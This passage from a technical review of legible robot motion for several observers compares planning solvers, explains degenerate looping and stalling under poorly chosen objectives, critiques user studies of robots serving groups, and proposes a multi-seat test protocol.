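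The method extends easily to several observers, although Persiani and Hellström consider only one. The planner generates the k plans once. The designer then scores each plan for each observer and applies any objective, such as the worst-off objective or a minimum score for everyone. Scoring takes a lot of computation. With 200 plans of about 15 actions and four goals, it requires solving roughly 12,000 small planning problems per observer. Because the planner generates the plans without considering John or Mary, the list may contain no plan that serves both, even if one exists.

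### Choosing a solver

The table matches each solver to a kind of problem. The last column is mostly inferred from how the solvers work, since the original tests used one observer. A "distinct" observer is one who can't share a belief with the others.

| Solver | Suitable problem | Guarantee | Effect of one more distinct observer |
|---|---|---|---|
| AO* | Small, with a short horizon | Optimal if it finishes and its estimates are safe | More work at each point of the search |
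| UCT | Many states, candidates or observers | None after a fixed number of simulations | One more belief update per simulated step |
| Grid-VI | Few states and few candidates | Yes | Multiplies the table |
| Grid-RTDP | As Grid-VI, but with a known start and limited time | Yes | Multiplies the table, but fills in only part of it |
| PoLMDP | Many states or goals, and each action is clear by itself | Exact only for its simpler reward | One more term in the reward |
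| PDDL planner | Certain outcomes and an existing task description | None beyond the k plans | Scores the same k plans again |

It helps to count the distinct observers first, because their number can affect the choice of method more than the size of the building does. Customers with the same view and β count as one observer even if their priors differ, so a grid is practical for ten of them. Three customers with different views count as three observers, and with more than two or three goals the designer will probably need UCT. For observers who see only part of what happens, Lepers and colleagues use heuristic search value iteration (HSVI), a POMDP solver that narrows the gap between upper and lower bounds on the value.

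A guarantee covers only the mathematical problem the designer wrote down. If Mary's real β is 1 and the model uses 3, a plan within 1 percent of the optimum may stop signaling before she understands it. When the observer models are rough guesses, improving them is probably more useful than strengthening the guarantee.

### Recognizing a bad solution

Miura warns that optimizing interpretability alone can produce degenerate behavior. One form is endless detours. In the blocks and logistics domains, Persiani and Hellström found loops of actions that could raise legibility without limit, and some plans grew to three to six times the necessary length.

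Averaging legibility over steps may be part of the reason the robot loops. Suppose a plan has legibility scores of 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 and 0.9, with an average of 0.675. If the robot adds 12 pointless steps while the score stays at 0.9, the average rises to 0.84, although the observer has learned nothing more. A penalty of 0.01 per step subtracts only 0.12 for the added steps, so looping still improves the plan's score. A penalty of 0.1 per step subtracts 1.2, which is more than the robot gains by looping.

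*Stalling* can result from a positive reward. If the reward at each step is the observer's belief in the true goal, a robot that keeps that belief at 0.9 gets 9 points for finishing in 10 steps and 90 for wandering for 100. If the reward is the belief minus 1, the totals are −1 and −10, so finishing sooner scores higher. The sticky door showed that a negative reward doesn't always prevent stalling, so a designer should also include an ordinary task cost.

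*Exaggeration that grows with more optimization* is easy to miss in a single run. With no penalty on length, Persiani and Hellström's average legibility gain rose from 1.43 to 1.54 when they doubled k from 100 to 200, while the average length rose from 1.47 to 2.09 times the minimum. Yammanuru and colleagues' paths also became more extreme with more rounds. A designer should therefore run the solver with several limits on computing time. If the score barely improves while the plan keeps getting longer, more computing time will only make the behavior stranger, and the objective needs a higher task cost or M0 among the candidates.

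When a plan looks strange, the designer can score it and a sensible plan under the same objective. The solver is at fault if the sensible plan scores higher, and the objective is at fault if the strange one does. If the solver approximates beliefs on a grid, the designer should also simulate the finished policy with exact beliefs and compare the result with the value computed on the grid. A large gap for one observer usually means that the grid is too coarse where that person's belief changes fastest.

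## Testing the plan with people who watch from different places

Most of the scores in the previous sections come from the same observer models that the planners used. A solver can raise Mary's predicted belief to 0.90 while a real person in her seat is still unsure. Few researchers have checked such predictions with people in more than one position. One team put three people in front of a robot at once. In two later studies, each participant watched online videos alone, which showed the robot from a particular seat.

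### Three people waiting for water

In *"Me and You Together"* (Faria, Silva and colleagues, 2017), a two-armed research robot called Baxter poured water for people in groups of three. The 33 participants were aged 19 to 33. In each round, all three people held out cups, and the robot filled the cups in random order. Participants had to work out whose cup was next, then help the robot if it was theirs or move their cup slightly away if it wasn't. They therefore took part in the task, whereas observers in the strict sense only watch.

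After a practice round, each group did one round with each of three types of motion. *Predictable* motion, in the 2013 sense, went directly to the cup. *Legible* motion took a wider path away from the other cups. *Hybrid* motion switched between the two according to hand-written rules. The robot moved directly if other cups closely surrounded the target, if only one cup remained, or if its arm had to approach from the side where other cups stood. It took the wider path if the other cups were all on one side and the arm could approach from the free side. In earlier trials, people had found wide movements more confusing than direct ones when possible targets were less than 50 centimeters apart.

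| Result | Predictable | Legible | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median time to recognize "my cup is next" | 2.63 s | 3.00 s | 1.70 s |
| Median time to recognize "someone else's cup is next" | 2.66 s | 1.59 s | 1.11 s |
| Movements that served the wrong person | 6 of 33 | 1 of 33 | 0 of 33 |
| People who found this motion the least confusing | 9 | 13 | 11 |

People recognized the robot's target significantly faster with hybrid motion than with either of the other motions, whether or not the cup was theirs. They also rated hybrid motion more legible. The differences in wrong servings were not statistically significant.

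The comparison between legible and predictable motion is less clear. Neither difference in reaction time was significant, but the p-value given for the times in the second row (0.77) is probably a misprint, because the reported test statistic (Z = −1.778) corresponds to about 0.08. Faria's thesis later describes a tendency for legible motion to help the person being served, which almost disappears for the others. The medians show the opposite. The thesis may be describing averages, which errors would have raised for predictable motion because the researchers counted each error as a reaction time of 8.5 seconds.

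People's opinions were a poor guide to what had happened, so a questionnaire alone would not have revealed most of the problem. Nine of the 33 chose predictable motion as the least confusing, although it caused six of the seven wrong servings.

Having people really watch together is a strength of the study, but it also makes it harder to tell what they learned from the robot. If John pushes his cup forward, Mary has a reason to think she isn't next, whatever the arm is doing. The person served last knew whose turn it was before the robot moved. The statistical tests treat the 33 people as independent, although people in the same group watched the same movements and could react to each other. Everyone also had nothing to do but wait for the robot, and Faria and colleagues wonder whether the result would hold for people busy with other activities.

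The rules may not work for other arrangements either. In the cafeteria example, where the right arm holds the pitcher and Mary's glass is close by on that side, the rules would select the direct movement that led to the collision. They would allow a wide approach from John's side only if the robot held the pitcher in its left arm. I infer this from the published rules, since the researchers didn't test that case.

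### A movement planned for the group

In their 2021 study, Faria and colleagues replaced the hand-written rules with a planner that maximizes average legibility over the users' viewpoints. Faria's thesis describes the test in detail. A soda can, a rubber duck and a telephone stood in a row on a table, and a simulated robot reached for one of them. One viewpoint was opposite the robot, and the other two were on either side of the table. The 315 online participants saw movements planned either for the whole group or for one user.

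Each participant watched three movements. For each movement, they saw videos that stopped after 6, 12 and 18 seconds, and after each video they guessed the object and rated their confidence. At the end, they rated how clear the movements had been.

| Result | Planned for the group | Planned for one user | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average clearness rating | 7.34 | 6.46 | 0.006 |
| Average confidence, out of 10 | 6.05 | 5.16 | < 0.001 |
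| Average time to a correct guess | 10.2 s | 11.3 s | 0.037 |
| Needed only 6 seconds | 79.6% | 68.5% | 0.004 |
| Needed all 18 seconds | 10.8% | 21.5% | 0.001 |

The last two rows leave out wrong answers, while the average times count each one as the full length of the video. If that length is 18 seconds, the published figures imply that people never settled on the right object in about 23 percent of cases with the group movement and 24 percent with the others. Planning for the group therefore seems to have helped people reach the right answer sooner without greatly increasing how many reached it.

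The p-values for time and confidence are probably too low. Faria used the Mann-Whitney test, whose statistic can't exceed the product of the two group sizes. With 315 people, that product is at most 24,806, but the statistic is 75,722 for time and 43,971.5 for confidence. Faria must have counted several answers from each person as if they came from different people. Each person gave only one clearness rating, so that result doesn't have this problem and is the most secure of the five.

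A more serious limitation for a mixed audience is that Faria pooled all the single-user movements and didn't break the results down by viewpoint. The group movement did better than the single-user movements taken together, but the pooled results don't show how much clarity someone loses when the robot stops planning for them alone, or whether the person with the worst view gained anything. An average clearness of 7.3 could mean 7.3 from every seat, or 9 from two seats and about 4 from the other. Pooling was a sensible way to keep one unusually good or bad viewpoint from deciding the comparison, but a designer with a minimum score for everyone needs separate results for each viewpoint.

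The study also didn't include direct, efficient movement for comparison, so it can't show whether a robot that ignored the viewpoints altogether would have done nearly as well.

### Five seats at one table

The restaurant study by Taylor and colleagues reports results for each seat. Each of its 300 participants watched 60 videos of a robot waiter approaching either their own table or another one. The videos covered every combination of two destinations, five seats at the participant's table and six paths. Five of the paths each took one seat's field of view into account, and the sixth was a baseline planned for someone who could see everything. The seats ran from A, with the poorest view, to E, with the best.

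While a video played, participants moved a slider to show which table they thought the robot was going to and how sure they were. The researchers counted the middle of the slider, 5 percent to either side of the center, as unsure. They then computed three measures:

- The *envelope of readiness* is the share of the path, counted back from the end, during which the person is correct without interruption.
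- *Clarity* is the person's average confidence in the right table over the whole path, from 0 to 1.
- *Moments of confusion* are the times when a person who had left the unsure zone goes back into it.

Suppose someone's confidence in the correct table at ten evenly spaced moments is 50, 60, 70, 52, 40, 50, 65, 80, 90 and 95 percent (invented numbers). She is correct throughout the last four moments, so her envelope of readiness is 40 percent. Her clarity is 0.65. She has two moments of confusion, when her confidence drops from 70 to 52 percent and when it rises from 40 to 50 percent. Her early correct guess raises her clarity but doesn't count toward her envelope, because she changed her mind. This makes the envelope the most useful of the three measures if a guest has to clear a space before the robot arrives.

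Paths planned for a particular seat improved both the envelope and clarity for seats A and B, whichever table the robot was approaching. For seat C, they helped when the robot came to the guest's table but lowered clarity when it went to the other one. For seats D and E, which had nearly complete views, they didn't help when the robot came to the guest's table.

Averaging over the seats would have hidden most of this, and might have suggested that accounting for the field of view makes no difference. Planning for a seat had no significant overall effect on clarity at either table, but its effect differed strongly between seats (F(4, 1104) = 9.2 for the other table and F(4, 1112) = 27.7 for the guest's own, both p < 0.001).

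The three measures also gave conflicting results. When the robot came to the guest's table, the baseline path caused fewer moments of confusion than the personalized path for three of the seats.

| Seat | Baseline | Path planned for the seat |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.34 | 0.59 |
| B | 0.38 | 0.81 |
| E | 0.18 | 0.31 |

Guests in A and B were therefore ready for longer at the end but changed their minds more often on the way. Taylor and colleagues trace much of the confusion to a sharp turn, after which people seemed to think the robot would pass them. Their model of the observer uses path efficiency, and by that measure the robot always looked more likely to be coming to the guest's table. In their comments, 158 participants mentioned the direction of movement as a cue, 92 mentioned the robot's eyes or where it was looking, and only 63 mentioned its distance from the tables. The planner used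 the wrong cue for many people, and changing the solver would not have fixed that.

The formula's extra weight on the center of a guest's view also made the robot's path less clear to the guest in seat E when it was coming to her table. It pulled the path toward the middle of her view, but a clear approach had to stay away from the line between the two tables. Taylor and colleagues suggest counting a point simply as visible or not visible for people with a complete view, although this could cause abrupt turns where the robot enters someone's view.

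Guests who watched a path made for someone else did significantly worse in individual comparisons only when the robot went to the other table. When the robot came to the guest's own table, the overall test showed differences (p < 0.001 for the envelope), but no individual comparison was significant. Perhaps the end of the approach gave everyone enough information, since all the paths finished by coming straight up to the table.

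The neighbor to the right of the targeted guest did consistently better than the one to the left, although both sat equally far from the target. Taylor and colleagues conclude from this that a guest's view matters more than her position, but the evidence is weak. Each seat farther to the right had a better view, and people in those seats may do better with any path. Comparing how far each neighbor fell short of her own best result would separate the quality of the seat from the effect of the path.

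Every participant also watched from all five seats, so someone who had just seen a path from E might recognize its first few meters from A. A real guest wouldn't have had that help. The random order spreads this effect across the conditions but doesn't remove it. Participants had to hold the slider for the video to play, so they paid closer attention than people eating dinner would.

### Paths for more than one guest, and the best time to be clear

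The restaurant study did not test a path planned for several guests together, although its researchers had considered one. In the 2021 workshop paper *Wait Wait, Nonverbally Tell Me*, Taylor, Mamantov and Admoni proposed two ways to combine the guests' fields of view. The planner could weight each moment by the sum of the guests' visibilities or by the lowest of them. They preferred the lowest because they wanted both guests to be ready at the same time.

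Using the lowest visibility resembles the worst-off objective, but it takes the minimum at each moment instead of across people's final scores. If John sees only the first half of the route and Mary only the second, the lower visibility is zero throughout. Every path then scores zero, even one that informs them both by curving left for John and then right for Mary. The workshop paper notes a milder version of this problem, in which the zone that everyone can see shrinks as the audience grows.

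The planned experiment would have compared a path made for two guests with paths made for each guest alone and for someone who sees everything. Each participant would have watched from only one seat, so that nobody saw the same path from two sides. The paper reports no results. The thesis proposal that the CMU Robotics Institute announced also involved several observers, but the abstract of Taylor's finished thesis mentions no test of a path made for more than one observer.

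In the thesis, Taylor also reanalyzed the restaurant data and found that later moments on the path affected people's understanding more than earlier ones, even where the early part wasn't ambiguous. This contradicts the usual weighting, which puts more emphasis on the robot being clear early.

Taylor then tested this in person with 32 people and a Fetch robot, a wheeled robot with one arm, which moved between six goals. In some cases the robot had to start by crossing an area where it could hardly communicate its destination. In those cases, people were confident of the robot's goal for longer when its path was legible later than when its path was designed to be legible early. This held whether or not participants had a second task to distract them. A path that becomes clear late suits a guest who only needs to know the goal by the time the robot arrives, but not Mary, who has to decide about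 her glass near the start.

### Studies from 2025 and 2026

A search for studies from these two years found none that measured legibility with several people watching the same robot at once, either in virtual reality or in person. It also found no new tests of explicability or predictability with several simultaneous observers. The water experiment's predictability ratings, which didn't differ significantly between the motions (p = 0.18), may be the only ones of their kind.

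The closest recent study, *Point of View* (Agrawal, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026), examined comfort. In virtual reality, 24 people watched a robot pass through a group of pedestrians, coming within 0.95 meters of the nearest one and 2.53 meters of the farthest. They saw the same movements from above and from the positions of the nearest and farthest pedestrians. They found the robot more disturbing from the nearest position than from the farthest (p = 0.008) or from above (p = 0.036). Ratings from above and from the farthest position hardly differed.

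A designer who checks a plan on a map could therefore approve a movement that bothers the person the robot passes. When the robot nodded to participants, they found it more sociable but no less disturbing. Each participant was alone and received the nod personally, so the study can't show how someone in a group would feel watching the robot nod to somebody else.

Colley, Kopp and colleagues (2026), in *eHMI for All*, tested whether one signal can serve people in different roles. In virtual reality, 40 participants took the parts of a pedestrian, a driver and a cyclist. They met a self-driving car with a band of light on all four sides, which pulsed when the car intended to yield. In all three roles, the light made people feel safer and increased their trust. Only its effect on perceived usability depended on the role or on distractions.

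This supports using a message for a mixed audience. However, the car always yielded to the participant, so everyone who thought the light was meant for them was right. If a pedestrian and a cyclist both see a light meant for only one of them, they could make the same mistake as John and Mary. Other road users appeared in some scenes, but the simulation controlled them, so the study couldn't test this.

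### A test protocol

No published study combines a plan made for several people with separate results for each of them and a record of what they do. The protocol proposed below would fill that gap by combining elements of the studies above. Nobody seems to have run it in full.

1. **Compare four kinds of plan.** For John and Mary, these are the plan for both, the plan for John alone, the plan for Mary alone and the most efficient plan. The single-observer plans show how much each person gives up so that the other can understand. The efficient plan shows whether planning for observers was worthwhile at all.
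2. **Start with one person per seat.** Each participant should watch from one seat only and should have had no part in building the observer models. Separate participants can't learn from each other, so their answers show what the movement alone conveys.
3. **Ask for beliefs.** At a few fixed moments, including the moment of decision, participants divide 100 points among the possible goals and "none of these". A single choice isn't enough to check a predicted belief. If everyone in Mary's seat gives the right goal 60 points, all of them will choose it, and a score of 100 percent correct will hide their doubt.
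4. **Record what people do.** Other participants should do a realistic task, such as eating or talking, and answer no questions until the end. The researcher records whether they move a glass or clear a space, when they do it and whether it was the right thing to do.
5. **Repeat the test with everyone present.** If Mary does better in a group than alone, she is probably learning from John's reactions. The analysis should then treat each group as one unit.
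6. **Report every seat, the lowest score and the mean**, along with the time and effort each plan required.

Recent work gives some reasons for steps 4 and 6. *Intent Representation and Human Distraction Modulate the Effects of Legible Robot Motion (2026)* treats smoother walking by people in a hallway, with lower acceleration and more regular paths, as a sign that a robot's motion has helped them. In *Legible Shared Autonomy (2026)*, a person and a robot arm share control, and the arm's motion shows which goal the robot thinks the person wants. This reduced people's control effort by 27 percent (47 percent in simulation) but lengthened the task from 9.91 to 11.13 seconds. A test that only asked people to guess the goal would have missed both effects.

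Online videos are reasonable for the early steps, but the later ones need a real room. *Legible and Intuitive Multi-modal Robot State and Intent Communication (2026)* compares the two settings, with the hypothesis that people find a robot's signals less legible in the real world because of their surroundings and the demands on their attention.

Chance can make the lowest-scoring seat look worse than it is. Suppose three seats all have a true average belief of 0.70, and beliefs within each seat have a standard deviation of 0.30. With 36 people per seat, each measured average has a standard error of 0.05, and the lowest of the three will be about 0.66 on average. A designer should therefore report the uncertainty for every seat and retest the apparent worst seat with new people before redesigning the plan around it.

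For a team that needs to be ready together, the period when everyone is ready is the shortest envelope of readiness in the group, because each person's envelope runs to the end of the path. This period has to be measured in actual groups, or in groups formed by combining individual results at random. Suppose John and Mary are each equally likely to be ready for 20 or 80 percent of the path, independently of each other. Each averages 50 percent, but the period they share averages only 35 percent.

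### Finding out what went wrong

A poor result can come from the observer model, the objective or the solver, and each needs a different fix. The table reuses the three invented paths for John and Mary, with a planner that maximizes their average score.

| Result | Likely fault | What to change |
|---|---|---|
| The planner returns C, although its own scores give A a higher average | Solver | Search longer or from more starting points |
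| The planner returns A and predicts a belief of 0.40 for Mary, but people in her seat report 0.15 | Observer model | Correct Mary's model and plan again |
| The planner returns A, its predictions are right, and people in Mary's seat move their glasses | Objective | Set a minimum for Mary or use the worst-off objective |

The solver check requires no participants, so it should come first. It also shows what went wrong if people understand the plan made for John alone better, on average, than the plan made for both. If John's plan also scores higher under the model, the solver failed to find the best solution. If the shared plan scores higher, the model incorrectly predicts how people read the movements.

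The pattern of wrong predictions helps locate a fault in the model. If only people in Mary's seat differ from the predictions, her sensor model is most likely at fault. If people in every seat are unexpectedly unsure which of the listed goals is right, that suggests a problem with β. If they give many points to "none of these", that suggests a problem with M0 or a missing candidate. The sharp turn in the restaurant suggests a problem with the likelihood model, since adjusting β wouldn't have made it account for heading.

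A planner that compares only one person's scores will still choose the same path if people are less certain than the model predicts, as long as the paths keep the same order for each person. With several observers or a minimum score, the size of the error also matters, because it can change whose score is lowest or whether a score meets the minimum.

If observers form the beliefs the planner predicted but the outcome is still bad, the objective is at fault. It may have rewarded early clarity when people needed it later, or the minimum level of clarity may have been too low for anyone to act on. A movement can also be clear but pass too close to someone, as in the pedestrian study, because the objective didn't account for comfort.

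Sometimes a test has too few people to find a fault. With the same standard deviation of 0.30, a test needs about 36 people per path in each seat to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference of 0.20 between two paths at the usual 5 percent significance level. For a difference of 0.012, the computed gain over a straight line in Yammanuru and colleagues' example, it would need about 9,800. If the planner predicts a gain that small, the designer can skip the study and use the straight line.
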